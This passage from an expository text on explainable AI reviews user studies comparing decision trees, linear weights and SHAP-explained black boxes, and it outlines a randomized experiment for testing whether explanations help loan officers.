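| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2: prices divided by ten | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3: own estimate before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4: no warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4: warning about the unusual rooms | 403 | 0.00 (not significant) |

The effect is small to moderate, and it disappeared when people made their own estimate first or received a warning. Both results are consistent with people overlooking the odd combination of rooms while they studied the weights. A lender could guard against this by asking loan officers to assess each application before they see the model, or by flagging unusual ones.

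The clear weights helped the researchers find a fault in the model, even though they hindered participants who were pricing one apartment after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the odd apartment. These experiments used linear models and gave no post-hoc explanations for the black boxes, so the size of the effect may be different when a tree is compared with a black box that has SHAP values.

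### Rules, weights and explained black boxes

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two formats for explaining the same black box. They trained neural networks to predict wine quality and whether mushrooms were edible. For each network, they fitted a surrogate tree of depth 2 or 3 and a weighted sum of three or six features. The 340 participants saw the tree, the weights or a mixture of both, and predicted the network's output for 40 cases.

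On the mushroom data, people who could see the tree were right in 78.7 per cent of cases, against 65.6 per cent for people who could see the weights. When the tree was hidden, its users' accuracy fell to 63.9 per cent on both data sets. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, and on the wine data people working from memory of them were right in 72.3 per cent of cases. The larger explanations were not significantly harder to use than the smaller ones.

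Each surrogate agreed with the network in 90 per cent of the test cases, so anyone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 90 per cent. Participants scored well below that, even though the trees needed at most three tests per case. Other readers might score even lower, because the study excluded 300 people who failed questions about the display and the explanations.

In a second task, people tried to flip the network's decision by changing one feature. On the wine data, they succeeded in 26.8 per cent of attempts with the tree and 43.6 per cent with the weights, while on the mushroom data there was no significant difference. Users of the tree made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past a threshold they remembered. But that threshold came from the surrogate tree, and the network's boundary could be elsewhere. If the tree itself made the decisions, a small step past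 the right threshold would be enough, so the wine result is stronger evidence against surrogate trees than against trees that make the decisions themselves.

An exact explanation may bring little measurable benefit. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave 200 people feature-importance explanations at four levels of correctness, from 55 to 100 per cent. People predicted a simulated AI's decisions less accurately at 55 and 70 per cent than at 100, but the difference between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance.

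In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) found that people understood SHAP explanations significantly less well for cases near the model's decision boundary. In lending, these include applicants who only just missed approval.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues compared interpretable models with black boxes on public-policy problems. According to a 2025 review, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, they found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable, and that more information about a model did not necessarily help. SHAP explanations of single cases were most useful when they differed substantially from the explanation of the whole model. This is evidence against assuming that people will understand a readable model better,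 but it does not isolate the effect of a small hard tree.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A lender could compare a tree with an explained black box by assigning loan officers at random to four groups.

| Model | What the officer sees with each prediction |
|---|---|
| Hard tree | The diagram, with the applicant's path marked |
| Black box | SHAP values |
| The same hard tree | SHAP values, without the diagram |
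| The same black box | A placebo explanation that contains no information about the model |

The main comparison is between the tree with its diagram and the black box with SHAP values. Using the tree twice shows whether any advantage comes from the diagram or from the model behind it. The placebo control follows Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They found that real feature-importance explanations were only marginally useful and sometimes led to worse decisions.

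The two models need equal accuracy on held-out applicants, and the lender has to measure the accuracy of the exact tree shown in the diagram. If the black box is more accurate, the lender should use a weaker version of it, since it can measure the effect of lower accuracy without testing any officers. The test should use applicants for whom both models give the same prediction, and the explanations should be of similar length. *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (2022) fixed the length at seven when comparing interpretable models with networks explained by LIME and Kernel SHAP.

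Both models also need the same planted error. The lender could remove from the training data most applicants over 60 who repaid their loans, then confirm that both models wrongly refuse older applicants equally often. Without such errors, an explanation that merely persuades people to agree with the model would look helpful. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based explanations often increased people's reliance on predictions even when the predictions were wrong.

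Each officer would then do the following:

1. Study 20 past applicants with the model's predictions and explanations. Officers in the SHAP groups also get a summary of the values across many applicants, so that they have an overview comparable to the diagram.
2. Predict the model's output for 20 new applicants, ten with the diagram or summary in view and ten from memory. Nobody sees an explanation of these particular cases.
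3. Decide on 40 further applications with the model's help, including eight that the planted error affects. Half of the officers in each group record their own judgement before they see the prediction.
4. Choose which of six age ranges contains a serious error. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) used a question of this kind with a deliberately weakened model.
5. Rate how clear the model was.

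For the lending decisions, the lender should count both the planted errors that officers correct and the good predictions they overturn. An officer who distrusts every prediction would catch every error but still make poor decisions. Comparing the officers' accuracy with the model's own would show whether their involvement helps.

The apartment experiments suggest that the differences may be small. Detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations with 80 per cent probability takes about 390 people per group, or nearly 1,600 across the four groups. A lender with only 40 loan officers could drop the two control groups and put 20 officers in each of the others, but would then reliably detect only gaps of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.
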